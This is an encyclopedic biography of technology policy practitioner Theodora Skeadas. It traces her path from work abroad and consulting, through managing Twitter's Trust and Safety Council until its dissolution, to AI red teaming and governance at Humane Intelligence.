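# Theodora Skeadas: from Twitter public policy to AI red teaming and governance

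## Education and work before Twitter

Theodora Skeadas is an American technology policy practitioner who writes safety rules for online services and tests AI systems. Before that, she worked for nonprofits in North Africa and Turkey, consulted for the US government, and worked on Twitter's public policy team until she was laid off in 2022. In a mid-2026 podcast interview, Inclusion Geeks' *Trust, Safety, and Responsible AI with Theodora Skeadas*, she listed her current positions: head of AI red teaming at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI models; community policy manager at the delivery company DoorDash; doctoral researcher in war studies at King's College London; co-chair of the board of the Integrity Institute, which represents trust and safety workers; and chair of the advisory board of All Tech Is Human, a responsible technology network.

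Trust and safety is an online company's work of writing and enforcing rules against abuse, fraud and other harm to users. A trust and safety team decides, for instance, whether a false post about polling hours breaks the rules and what should happen to the account that posted it. Platform governance is broader and includes all the rules, procedures and outside pressures, including laws, that determine what an online service allows and how it treats users.

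AI governance covers the rules, practices and oversight that people apply to AI systems as they build, release and use them. Much of it now concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests. Red teaming is testing in which people interact with an AI system to find its failures, which reviewers then check and analyse. Skeadas likened red teaming to stress-testing in an interview about technology and gender, Gender Security Project's *Feminist Tech Geopolitics with Theodora Skeadas*.

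### Harvard, Morocco and Turkey

Skeadas graduated from Harvard College in May 2012 with a BA in philosophy and government. According to All Tech Is Human's profile *Theodora Skeadas*, she minored in Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations, Modern Standard Arabic and Modern Greek, and also studied French, Spanish, Turkish and Moroccan Arabic. She told Inclusion Geeks that her main interest at college was ethics in times of conflict, with a focus on the Middle East and North Africa. She received a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School in 2016, a date The Harvard Crimson confirms. Her field there was international trade and finance.

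Before her master's, Skeadas worked for nonprofits abroad. She describes this work in a 2026 essay for Harvard FAS Career Services. In Morocco, she worked in Casablanca and Rabat for organisations concerned with education, young people, poverty and conflict resolution. She spoke French with immigrant women from countries such as Mali, Niger and Mauritania, and used Moroccan Arabic to teach children and women in a low-income neighbourhood of Casablanca. She also spent a summer in the West Bank leading academic, sports and arts programmes for young Palestinian refugees. She worked in Greece too, according to the essay, and in Costa Rica, according to *Theodora Skeadas*, a speaker biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

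Skeadas spent a year in Turkey on a Fulbright fellowship, a US government grant for study, teaching or research abroad. She taught at Akdeniz University and researched what kept young Syrian refugees out of work in southeast Turkey and Kurdish Iraq. All Tech Is Human places the fellowship only in Turkey, while older profiles from Harvard W3D and from Eureka Ensemble, on whose advisory board she sat, place it in Turkey and Iraq, probably because her research covered both.

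In the 2026 essay, Skeadas traces her interest in online speech to this period. She says she lived in Morocco during the Arab Spring revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, and in Turkey during the Gezi Park protests of 2013, which grew from a dispute over an Istanbul park into mass opposition to the government. She recalls that Twitter and similar services gave democratic movements a place to talk and organise, but also carried hateful behaviour and disinformation. She told the Gender Security Project that women who were journalists, candidates, elected officials or activists faced violence online, alongside campaigns of false information and platform manipulation. She also remembers arguments over anti-Muslim bias in platforms' algorithms, and over mental health and suicide. Governments, she writes, blocked internet services to control the conversation.

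When a service lets people reach thousands of strangers without an editor's consent, an organiser can use it to announce a march, and an anonymous user can use it to threaten the woman who reports on the march. A government that cuts off the service silences both of them. Stopping the threats without silencing the organiser requires a more targeted approach, such as rules about particular kinds of conduct and people to enforce them. Skeadas later worked on rules of that kind.

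Her recollections deserve some caution, because she may well have connected her time in Casablanca to content rules partly in hindsight. She names no specific shutdown or campaign of abuse, and she gave these accounts more than a decade later, when online harm was already her profession. Older profiles describe the same jobs as community empowerment, conflict resolution and poverty alleviation, and don't mention social media. In a profile by The Harvard Crimson (2021), written while she was running for Cambridge City Council, she spoke of wealth inequality, an early wish to become a diplomat, and a political awakening at the Kennedy School before the 2016 election. None of this contradicts her later account, and a council candidate has good reason to talk about inequality rather than algorithms.

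### Six years at Booz Allen Hamilton

After her master's degree, Skeadas joined the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where she worked on federal government projects. She was a senior consultant by June 2017, according to a local news report that took her job title from her LinkedIn page, Cambridge Day's *Skeadas, who considered run for council, will instead manage Siddiqui campaign* (2017). Later profiles list her as an associate.

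She told Inclusion Geeks that she had studied how organisations used social media to spread their message, and had used social media data to learn what populations thought about political, social and military questions. According to her Harvard essay, she studied the Islamic State (ISIS), which used social media to recruit tens of thousands of members, and Al Shabaab, the armed Islamist group in Somalia, which relied on radio. She also examined how Turks used digital media to organise around the 2017 constitutional referendum, in which voters approved a much stronger presidency, and how Eastern Europeans responded on social media to NATO's military expansion in their region.

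The methods she names are sentiment analysis, natural language processing (the use of computers to analyse human language), econometrics and Tableau, a program for charting data. Sentiment analysis estimates whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude. In its simplest form, an analyst gives words numerical values, adds up the values in each post and averages the totals.

In an invented example, an analyst has three posts about a referendum and a word list that gives "hope", "strong" and "great" a value of +1 each, and "afraid" a value of −1.

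- "Voting yes on Sunday, full of hope for a strong country" scores +2.
- "I am afraid of what one man will do with this power" scores −1.
- "Great, the lights went out at the polling station again" scores +1.

The average is (2 − 1 + 1) / 3, or about +0.67, which suggests a cheerful public mood. A human reader would notice that the third post is sarcastic and score it −1, bringing the average down to zero. More advanced systems catch some of these errors by learning from examples that people have labelled rather than using a fixed list. An analyst with an average for every day could then use econometrics, a set of statistical methods for estimating how one quantity changes with another, to check whether the mood shifted after a particular speech.

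Even with better language software, measuring opinion from posts is difficult because people who post about a referendum are not a random sample of those who vote in it, and a few hundred fake accounts can skew the average. Analysts measuring opinion therefore also have to look for manipulation, so Skeadas's two subjects, public sentiment and disinformation, were hard to separate. How her teams dealt with this is unknown. In describing the work, Skeadas does not name the agencies that commissioned the studies or any published report, and outsiders cannot judge how accurate the estimates were.

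Descriptions of the job have also changed over time, with later biographies emphasizing the part of the work that led towards Twitter. Harvard W3D's profile lists business strategy, cyber security and counter-terrorism, and Eureka Ensemble's mentions cyber security in the Middle East and North Africa. By 2025, the IAPP biography listed public sentiment, social movements and disinformation. These descriptions could all be accurate, since consultants change projects often, and Skeadas's own essay includes nearly all of these topics.

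Skeadas says that during these years violent groups, peaceful protesters and journalists all became more sophisticated at using social media. She told Inclusion Geeks that she was watching them from a national security perspective, with a focus on counter-terrorism. An analyst in that position can report that a recruiter's posts are reaching people, but has no say over whether the platform leaves them up.

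While consulting, she also managed Sumbul Siddiqui's successful 2017 campaign for Cambridge City Council, worked as operations manager on the comedian Jimmy Tingle's 2018 campaign for lieutenant governor of Massachusetts, and served from 2019 as executive director of Cambridge Local First, a small-business association (Cambridge Day, 2021).

### Chronology up to Twitter

Local newspapers covered Skeadas because of her part in city politics, and their dated reports help establish the order of events, which her own biographies leave unclear. She ran for Cambridge City Council in 2021. Cambridge Day's candidate page from that race, *Challenger running for City Council for the first time*, describes her background at the time. The City of Cambridge's *11-2-21 Cambridge Municipal Election Preliminary Unofficial Results* (2021) does not list her among the nine winners.

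| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lives in Morocco during the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions | Harvard FAS Career Services |
| May 2012 | BA, Harvard College | All Tech Is Human |
| Before the master's | A year in Morocco and a Fulbright year in Turkey | All Tech Is Human |
| 2016 | Master in Public Policy, Harvard Kennedy School | The Harvard Crimson |
| By June 2017 | Senior consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton; manages Siddiqui's campaign | Cambridge Day |
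| 2018 | Operations manager for Tingle's campaign | Cambridge Day |
| 2019 | Becomes executive director of Cambridge Local First | Cambridge Day |
| By autumn 2021 | Public policy adviser with Twitter | Cambridge Day |
| November 2021 | Stands for Cambridge City Council and is not elected | City of Cambridge |
| Late 2022 | Loses her post at Twitter | Inclusion Geeks |

Sources differ on when Skeadas lived in Morocco. She writes that she was there during the revolutions of 2011, but the Crimson's 2021 profile says she worked there after graduating, which she did in May 2012. Both may be right if she went twice, as she told Inclusion Geeks that she spent her summers in the region and then some years after college. A summer visit in 2011 would have coincided with Morocco's constitutional referendum that July, but not with the fall of the Tunisian and Egyptian presidents in January and February.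 Those months were in the middle of the academic year, and no account mentions a term abroad.

Skeadas has given two different accounts, within months of each other, of when she lived in Turkey. In the Harvard essay she wrote that she lived there during the Gezi Park protests, which began in late May 2013, but in the podcast she said she lived there just after them. The Kennedy School's master's normally takes two years, so a student who finished in 2016 would have started in autumn 2014. Skeadas would then have had about two years free after college, enough for the year in Morocco and the year in Turkey that All Tech Is Human records. The Harvard Crimson lists Morocco first. If she went in that order, her Fulbright year in Turkey began in autumn 2013 and "just after" is correct. The reverse order would have put her in Turkey when the protests began. The podcast version fits the other evidence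 slightly better, but this conclusion depends on the order of items in one newspaper sentence.

Skeadas reports six years at Booz Allen and two at Twitter, but only about six and a half years separate her master's degree in mid-2016 from the Twitter layoffs of late 2022. Either the jobs overlapped, she rounded up, or she counts work for the firm from before she had the degree. Nothing in the published biographies supports the last explanation, and she told Inclusion Geeks that she joined government consulting after the master's.

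Skeadas's jobs most likely overlapped. Her 2021 candidate page lists her in a single line as a consultant and data scientist in defence and intelligence, a policy adviser with Twitter and executive director of Cambridge Local First. That line is under the heading "Background", so one of the jobs could already have ended. Still, she normally held several jobs at once. Eureka Ensemble's profile lists Booz Allen and Cambridge Local First together, and All Tech Is Human's lists Cambridge Local First with Twitter. The Cambridge Local First job could fit around a full-time one because it was supposed to take only 15 hours a week, a figure that became a running joke at the farewell party described in Cambridge Day's *Cambridge Local First welcomes a director* (2024).

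The exact date Skeadas started at Twitter is uncertain. Counting back two years from the layoffs gives late 2020. Cambridge Day's February 2021 report on the launch of her council campaign does not mention Twitter, but it also leaves out Booz Allen, so the omission is weak evidence that she had not yet started. She was advising the company on public policy by autumn 2021 at the latest.

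## Twitter's Trust and Safety Council and its dissolution

Skeadas was on Twitter's public policy team, but she told Inclusion Geeks that she worked between public policy and trust and safety. The public policy team dealt with lawmakers and civil society on free speech, privacy and online safety. It also handled requests from governments and civil rights groups to remove content, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. Much of Skeadas's job was to share what outside groups knew with colleagues developing rules and products.

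### Her tasks

Skeadas managed the Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer body of outside organisations that advised Twitter on policies and products. She also managed a trusted partners programme through which journalists and human rights defenders could get timely help from the company. In her essay for Harvard FAS Career Services, she lists the problems it dealt with as platform manipulation, impersonation, fraud, human trafficking, terrorism and child sexual abuse material.

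Such a channel is meant to speed up the response. If an impostor opens an account in a reporter's name and starts writing to her sources, an ordinary complaint may wait in a long queue while the sources reply. A partner the staff already know can vouch for the reporter straight away. Skeadas gives no figures for how many reports came in or how quickly staff acted on them, so it is hard to tell how well the programme worked.

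She ran a hub of trust and safety research for her own team and sent out a monthly newsletter on new studies of human rights and privacy. She did similar work for the staff responsible for civic integrity, which meant protecting elections and other civic processes from deception and manipulation. Of other projects, she says only that she "supported" Twitter's crisis response and the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium.

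The consortium gave outside researchers data on influence operations that Twitter had traced to governments. Twitter had published such data openly since October 2018. By early 2022, it had released 37 datasets covering 17 countries and more than 200 million posts, according to the company, now called X. In the public files, Twitter used codes to hide the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, in case it had included a genuine user by mistake. Consortium members received the unhidden account names after signing an agreement on how they would use and protect the data.

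Twitter shared data from about 15 operations with partners such as the Stanford Internet Observatory during a pilot in 2022, and in September it invited other researchers to apply (Silicon Republic, *Twitter opens content moderation consortium to researchers globally*, 2022). The Stanford team published at least three papers from the data. One of them, according to Dang's *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (2023), dealt with US-linked attempts to spread pro-Western narratives abroad. Twitter was therefore willing to give researchers material that embarrassed its home country.

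### How the council worked

Twitter set up the council in February 2016, announcing more than 40 organisations and experts from 13 regions as founding members. *Just another 'black box'?*, published by openDemocracy that year, called the approach "more problematic than adequate". Twitter later conceded part of the complaint about secrecy, writing in *Strengthening our Trust and Safety Council* that it had not told the public enough about its meetings with activists and other organisations.

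That 2019 post also announced a new structure, after members had asked for a broader membership and deeper conversations. From 2020 the council had four permanent advisory groups:

- online safety and harassment
- digital and human rights
- child sexual exploitation
- suicide prevention and mental health

Twitter added temporary groups for particular problems. One advised on the Content Governance Initiative, an attempt to write down common principles for how staff made rules, enforced them and heard appeals. Skeadas helped develop the initiative.

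Staff consulted members while a product or policy was still in draft and easy to change. Twitter's *Our continued collaboration with trusted partners* reported in 2021 that the company had brought thirteen projects to the council over the past year. Members also advised on Safety Mode, a feature that temporarily blocks accounts sending abuse, and helped explain new rules to the public. They could not make decisions, and they did not review disputes over particular posts.

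Skeadas recalled in 2026 that the council had "either 60 or 80" member organisations. *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022), an Associated Press report, put the number at around 100. Skeadas said she was speaking from memory, and more than three years had passed. The figures might also differ because the larger one includes members of the temporary groups and hers does not, but neither source explains its count.

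### The rule on dehumanising language

The best-documented consultation began in 2018, before Skeadas joined, and ended while she was running the council. Twitter asked the public to comment on a draft rule that would have forbidden users to "dehumanize anyone based on membership in an identifiable group", even in posts with no particular target. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected in its statement *Twitter* that the draft failed to address existing concerns.

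Twitter's *Updating rules against hateful conduct* reported more than 8,000 responses in two weeks from people in over 30 countries. According to another edition of the post, *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019), many respondents thought "identifiable group" was too broad. They wanted to remain free to use such language about political groups and hate groups.

In July 2019 Twitter adopted a much narrower rule that covered only religious groups. It would delete a post comparing a religious community to rats or maggots, for example. Rights groups quoted in DW's *Twitter bans posts calling religious groups vermin* said this did not go far enough and asked Twitter to protect all groups. Twitter then planned a temporary working group on dehumanisation alongside the council's permanent groups, and widened the rule in stages. According to a later update to Twitter (2019), by December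 2021 the rule also covered caste, age, disability, disease, race, ethnicity, national origin, gender, gender identity and sexual orientation.

The public comments visibly affected the final text, which protects a fixed list of categories and leaves out political groups and hate groups. The council's effect is harder to trace, because Twitter chose which partner to quote and did not publish the advice it turned down. Twitter wrote that it had worked with the council and other organisations, and quoted the Singapore interfaith group Roses of Peace on how the group had helped the company account for cultural differences that mattered to migrants.

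Skeadas says she worked on a public consultation about how Twitter should treat posts by world leaders, which the company held after suspending Donald Trump's account in January 2021. It accepted submissions in fourteen languages, according to Twitter (2021). In a letter to a UK parliamentary inquiry that July, Twitter (2021) reported nearly 49,000 responses between 19 March and 12 April. It said early findings pointed to a policy that covered more people than world leaders and promised a framework by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have published one.

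### The takeover and the end of the council

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. In early November the company laid off about 3,700 people, according to IANS's *Twitter lays off more employees from public policy team* (2022). Skeadas kept her job. Musk announced a new "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, then dropped the idea. Eirliani Abdul Rahman, a member of the Trust and Safety Council since 2016, told Fortune (2022) that Twitter stopped reaching out to the council after the takeover.

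On 8 December, Abdul Rahman resigned with Anne Collier and Lesley Podesta. Their letter, *Members of Twitter's Trust & Safety Council Resign in Protest* (Abdul Rahman and Collier), cited research by two advocacy groups that found slurs against Black Americans had risen by 202% since the takeover and slurs against gay men by 58%. These figures do not measure how many people saw the posts. The three also objected to Twitter's plan to rely more on automated moderation, because software can miss a new form of abuse until a detectable pattern emerges.

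Musk answered on Twitter that it was "a crime" that the members had refused for years to act against child exploitation. Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* reports that Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, called this false. The council had no power over enforcement, so it could not have refused to act. If Musk also meant Twitter's former managers, his claim is inconsistent with the company's own figures. Twitter's *Annual Compliance Report* (2022), written for a New Zealand industry code, states that the company suspended 596,997 accounts for child sexual exploitation in the second half of 2021. The figure does not show how much abuse Twitter missed, so a charge that it did too little would be harder to dismiss.

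The members who had resigned became targets of online attacks. On Monday 12 December, some of those who remained emailed Twitter to demand that it stop misrepresenting the council's role. They were due to meet Ella Irwin, the new head of trust and safety, and other company staff that evening. Less than an hour before the meeting, Twitter dissolved the council by email. It wrote that it was reconsidering how to bring outside views into its work and that the council was "not the best structure to do this", without explaining why. It also promised "bilateral or small group meetings", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a council member (CPJ, 2022).

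Two days later, sixteen former members replied in their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). They wrote that they had never made decisions about posts or accounts and had no say in how Twitter dealt with illegal content. They accused Twitter's leaders of spreading disinformation that exposed members to abuse. They added that since the takeover Twitter had not consulted the full council and had repeatedly moved its meetings, although senior staff had assured them that the work would continue. The email came on the same day as the members' complaint, but it may not have been retaliation, because Twitter had by then neglected the council for six weeks and may have planned to close it anyway.

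Skeadas lost her job nine days after the council ended. Twitter cut roughly 30 employees on Wednesday 21 December, about half of them from the policy team, according to *More Twitter workers were just laid off, including half the policy team* (Robison, 2022). "Yesterday was my last day at Twitter," Skeadas tweeted on 22 December (Gizmodo Australia, 2022). She wrote that she was proud of the team's efforts to protect people in conflicts in Iran, Ukraine and Libya, and especially of managing the council "until it was dissolved last week" (HRKatha). On LinkedIn she added, "The work still matters!", according to Gizmodo's *Somehow, Twitter Finds More Workers to Layoff*.

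### Civic integrity before and after Musk

Skeadas later discussed these events with Rebecca Thein, a former technical programme manager for Twitter's information integrity work, on the Integrity Institute podcast episode *Civic Integrity at Twitter Pre- and Post-Elon Musk*. They talked about how Twitter chose which elections to prioritise, how it labelled candidates' accounts, and how badly the takeover hurt the civic integrity team. The episode notes list these questions but not the answers.

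The notes also put the share of the workforce that left at around 90%, which is too high for the period when Skeadas was there. Robison reported a fall from 7,500 employees to roughly 2,000 by the day after Skeadas was cut, a loss of about 73%. The podcast's figure might describe a later date or particular teams, but the notes apply it to the whole workforce.

After Musk's takeover, Twitter fired the person who led its policy for the 2022 US midterm elections, according to *Musk's Twitter shake-up could deliver a critical blow to social media research*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre. Researchers and activists who had spent years building contacts at Twitter said nobody was answering their reports of disinformation, according to WIRED's *Twitter’s Moderation System Is in Tatters* (2022). The problem was acute in Brazil, which held a presidential run-off days after the takeover.

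Twitter also limited its protection of elections before Musk took over. In March 2021, it stopped enforcing its civic integrity policy on claims about the 2020 US election because it had designed the policy to apply only during an event, according to Engadget's *Twitter's misinformation policy doesn't cover the 2020 elections anymore*.

### The council as self-governance

Skeadas describes the council as an example of self-governance. She told Inclusion Geeks that platforms faced little binding regulation, so companies relied on their own trust and safety teams to decide which guardrails a product needed, such as age checks or prompts asking users to think again before they post. The council brought outside expertise into those decisions. She argues that new laws may supplement this work but take a long time to arrive, and that the teams do a lot of good in the meantime.

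Some evidence supports that last claim. In 2021, though no law required it, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to send a reply containing harmful language. In its New Zealand report, the company wrote that English-speaking users in the US changed or deleted the reply over 30% of the time, and Portuguese-speaking users in Brazil around 47%.

The council had less power than the term "self-governance" can suggest. Alex Holmes, a member, wrote when it closed that it had never been a governing body. Patricia Cartes, the former employee who set it up, told the Associated Press that its end meant "no more checks and balances", but the council could not stop a decision. Members could give advice and, if Twitter ignored it, complain in public or resign. Their influence depended on managers who wanted to listen, and Musk could end the arrangement with one email. The sixteen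 former members condemned Twitter's decision to close the council but did not claim that it broke any obligation.

Before the takeover, Twitter had accepted about 50 researchers into its research consortium and had been preparing at least a dozen new datasets. Nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium had left by January 2023, Dang reported. Members received no data for at least two months after the takeover, although Twitter never formally closed the programme. Twitter had set up the consortium voluntarily, as it had the council, so it could let the programme lapse, which a law might have prevented.

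The EU's Digital Services Act, which was due to take full effect in early 2024, would require platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to respond to data requests from researchers vetted by the EU. Companies that broke the law could face fines of up to 6% of their global revenue. The requirement would apply whether or not Twitter kept the consortium's staff. Irwin told Reuters that Twitter intended to comply and had many employees working on it, but one of Robison's sources said that all the experts who understood the legislation had gone.

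## The move from platform governance to AI governance

After Twitter laid her off in December 2022, Skeadas became an independent consultant. Her first clients worked on online abuse and disinformation, and she later moved into AI.

### Consulting on abuse and disinformation

The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American nonprofit that supports democracy abroad, wanted technology companies to do more about online violence against women in politics. Skeadas helped it compile a tracker of the recommendations civil society groups had already made. *Platform Accountability*, by Schwalbe and Skeadas, counts 563 recommendations in 24 reports, 297 of them for platforms. Of the platform recommendations, 28% are for transparency, 25% for customisation and only 6% for better content moderation. Customisation means tools that let users shape what they see, such as a filter that moves abusive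 messages into a separate dashboard, where the target can go through them with people she trusts.

Schwalbe and Skeadas also report that transparency and related themes account for over 56% of recommendations. Adding the other themes they list brings the total to 107%, so some recommendations presumably count under more than one theme. The tracker measures how often groups asked for a change, not whether the change works.

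NDI then held focus groups with platform staff on why a company would pay for such changes. Skeadas and Schwalbe (2023) presented the findings that August in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, arguing that protecting women is good business because it attracts users, keeps them active, reassures advertisers and lowers legal risk. They gave no revenue figures, and abuse can also hold people's attention, so a company that had just cut its safety team to save money could reasonably ask for more proof.

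Skeadas also led a discussion of ethics and society at a workshop on the harassment of women in politics, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. Later she helped organise a conference in Kenya on gendered disinformation for about 65 people from civil society and government. She told the Gender Security Project that the conference's recommendations were for governments and included new laws and work on social and cultural barriers.

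The Integrity Institute's *About Us* page lists other clients: the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Committee to Protect Journalists, the Partnership on AI, the consulting firm Duco, and the W7, which advises the G7 countries on gender equality. Skeadas writes that her consulting covered journalist safety and government efforts against disinformation, but does not say which clients this work was for.

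Her AI work started with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. It continued with Humane Intelligence and the Effective Institutions Project, which works on how important institutions make decisions. She told Inclusion Geeks that her work covered AI governance, responsible AI and AI safety. Only her work for Humane Intelligence is clearly documented in publications. In her own accounts, she names no report or tool from her work with the other two.

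### Her posts since 2023

Many online profiles of Skeadas are out of date. The Integrity Institute's staff page still gives her old title at Humane Intelligence, and All Tech Is Human still lists her as a strategic adviser. Her latest positions in the table come from her March 2026 essay for Harvard FAS Career Services and the June 2026 podcast.

| Organisation | Earlier position | Latest position |
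|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | None known | Community policy manager, full-time, since about spring 2024 |
| Humane Intelligence | Chief of staff, until at least September 2025 | Head of red teaming, part-time, by March 2026 |
| Integrity Institute | Director | Board co-chair, by March 2026 |
| All Tech Is Human | Strategic adviser, from soon after Twitter | Advisory board chair, by March 2026 |
| King's College London | None known | Part-time doctoral researcher, by March 2026 |

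About sixteen months after Twitter laid her off, Skeadas took a full-time job at DoorDash, where she writes trust and safety policies and deals with fraud. She therefore had a full-time employer for most of her time as a consultant, although she told Inclusion Geeks that she was "entirely" independent for a few years after Twitter.

The Integrity Institute is a think tank whose members are current and former engineers, researchers and policy specialists from large social media companies. It publishes research, and its staff advise regulators such as Britain's Ofcom. Foundations and individual donors fund the institute, which it says keeps it independent of technology companies' money. Some directors nevertheless work for online companies, including Skeadas at DoorDash and Jennifer Kelly at eBay. These jobs give them first-hand knowledge of the industry, but may make it awkward for them to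 criticise their employers.

All Tech Is Human is broader and easier to join. It is a project of the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, and runs gatherings, an online community and a job board for people interested in responsible technology. Skeadas was in its first group of affiliates, and she holds sessions on how to find work in the field. She suggests there that people look beyond the largest companies to consulting firms and vendors that sell fraud detection or identity checks, because companies have cut their safety teams and the US government has laid off many of its specialists.

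For her doctorate in the Department of War Studies, she examines whether just war theory can help govern online platforms. Just war theory is a body of ethical thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. By its principles, a war must have a just cause and be a last resort, and soldiers must spare civilians and avoid harm out of proportion to the military gain.

Skeadas has not explained in interviews which of these principles she would transfer. Proportionality looks like the easiest, since a moderator can ask whether a warning would work as well as a ban. Authority is harder because the theory normally reserves the right to wage war for states, and a company that writes, enforces and judges its own rules has no similar mandate.

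### From posts to models

In Skeadas's account of the move from trust and safety to AI governance, safety teams grew after the 2016 US election, when false political information became a public concern, and again during the pandemic, then shrank after late 2022. By then AI companies needed people with the same skills, and she says OpenAI and Anthropic hired many former employees of Meta, Twitter and Google.

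Skeadas also compares the methods of the two fields, because shared staff would not prove that the old methods work on a new product. A social media company writes a rule, for instance against false information in a crisis. Software looks for posts that break the rule, because there are too many for people to read. The company removes the posts it finds this way and suspends repeat offenders. It may also keep a deny list of terms that users cannot post. Since the software makes mistakes, users need a way to appeal.

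An AI developer can also use a deny list to stop a model from producing certain words. It can train the model to recognise related terms missing from the list and to refuse requests likely to lead to harmful content. It can also forbid entire categories of use. Skeadas gives the example of Anthropic, which tried to limit how the US government used its models, but the government refused. The EU's AI Act similarly bans some uses and imposes extra duties on others it classifies as high-risk. Skeadas concludes that much of what platform staff learned about guardrails is useful again.

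Appeals are a hard case for this argument, and Skeadas does not discuss them. A removed post still exists on the company's servers, so a reviewer can compare it with the rule and put it back. If a chatbot wrongly refuses to answer a nurse's question about a drug overdose, the reviewer has no stored answer to restore. The nurse can ask again and may get a different reply, because a chatbot's wording is usually partly random. A reviewer who agrees with the nurse can have the developer change the model or its filters, but that also changes the answers other people get, including someone who asks about overdoses in order to poison a relative.

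The randomness also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a request 2% of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see nothing wrong, but in 100 independent tries the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Unlike a moderator, who can decide what to do with a post by reading it, a developer has to estimate how often a model fails.

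Her comparison therefore works best for rules about customers and uses. An AI company can suspend an account and hear the owner's appeal, much as Twitter could. But it has to use repeated testing to catch many of the problems in its product's answers that a platform would catch through appeals. It also can't blame the user as easily, since its own product wrote the text.

A single set of rules fits some cultures badly, and this problem has carried over almost unchanged from platforms to AI. Skeadas told the Gender Security Project about a photograph of a young Sri Lankan couple holding hands in a park, which someone took and shared without their consent. It damaged their reputations, but the platforms left it up because they saw nothing sexual in it. Her example for AI is mourning. A Navajo woman told her that her community avoids speaking of the dead or displaying their pictures, while Skeadas's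 Greek American family does both. People from these two backgrounds might want quite different help from a chatbot after a death. Users could tell the model about their background, but Skeadas says there are powerful arguments for and against this.

### Human review, social scores and government

Skeadas wants a person to check an AI system's recommendation before a company acts against a user, for instance by closing an account. She also recommends weekly or monthly audits that compare the system's decisions with those of human reviewers. She thinks the company should retrain or stop using a system that wrongly flags too many people. She would also check for bias, such as a hiring tool favouring Ivy League graduates.

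A hypothetical fraud check shows why the review has to come before the penalty. A company receives 1,000 photographs from customers, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are fake. Its software correctly flags 45 fakes and wrongly flags 95 genuine pictures. The false positive rate, the share of genuine pictures it flags, is 95 / 950, or 10%, but 95 of the 140 customers it accuses, about 68%, have done nothing wrong. Her audit assumes a human who judges perfectly, as she acknowledges. Real reviewers make mistakes, and one with hundreds of cases to clear may approve whatever the software suggests.

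She opposes social scoring, in which an authority or company combines information about a person's life into a general measure of worth. She objects that the data are flawed and the consequences can be severe. She accepts that a rating for a driver or an Airbnb host has some use, but warns against relying on it because dissatisfied customers are more likely to leave reviews. She told Inclusion Geeks that the EU had banned social scoring and called the ban reasonable. However, the ban applies only when a score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from.

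Skeadas would welcome government use of AI to cut paperwork and help officials deliver public services. She objects to its use in war without enough human oversight, and to surveillance of peaceful protesters. In June 2026 Skeadas, who had spent six years analysing social media for federal agencies, called the US government "increasingly authoritarian" and said that this made its use of the technology more worrying.

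### The people who do the testing

Content moderation has another lesson for AI about the people who do the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teamers with content moderators. The essay, by four Microsoft researchers, draws on earlier studies and contains no new data or inside information from Microsoft.

Social media companies at first let their own engineers decide what was harmful, and those engineers often underestimated the abuse of women and minorities. AI companies could repeat the mistake. Staff testers usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment or talk about it publicly. Companies have given some outside experts credits or prestige instead of money, and have sent other testing to contractors whose workers have less protection.

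Moderators who look at violent or abusive material for long periods can develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers see similar material, but they also have to provoke it. A red teamer may spend a day thinking like a trafficker or a racist, and doing it well means having to read worse output. Gillespie and colleagues warn that acting against one's own values in this way can cause "moral injury", a lasting distress or guilt. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on red teamers themselves. They also caution that organisers cannot conclude an event was harmless because nobody used the therapist on call, since people may avoid asking for help.

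Skeadas has raised the same concern about data labellers, who sort and mark the examples used to train AI. She told the Gender Security Project about workers in India who look at deepfakes every day and need support to avoid burning out. In 2026 she described more than 1,000 layoffs at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, after it lost a contract with Meta. She was also one of eight people who organised a workshop at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) proposed looking for ways to expand red teaming, partly through automation, without losing human expertise or neglecting testers' well-being. Gillespie and colleagues are warier of automation because they fear it could draw money and attention away from the people who still do the work.

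### The UNESCO playbook

The abuse of women online, which Skeadas had worked on earlier, became a subject for AI testing when UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence for senior diplomats and its own staff. Participants tested models for stereotypes about women and for technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which is abuse aimed at people because of their gender and carried out or worsened through digital tools. UNESCO then published *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025), a guide for groups that want to run such tests themselves. It assumes that most participants have no technical training.

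The guide distinguishes unintended harm from harm a user is trying to cause. Its example of unintended harm is a teacher who asks a model to assess a pupil's aptitude for mathematics. Testers entered the same school record twice, once for a girl called Chineme and once for a boy called David. The model described both as capable, but it predicted that David would do even better and made Chineme's progress conditional on opportunities to build her confidence.

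That difference could matter if thousands of teachers used the tool, but one pair of answers is weak evidence of gender bias. The model might have worded David's report differently on a second try. The names also differ in more than gender, since Chineme is a Nigerian name and David is common in many countries. A stronger test would use several names from the same background, repeat each request many times, and ask people who cannot see the names to judge the replies. Chowdhury and colleagues caution against condemning a whole system over one biased result.

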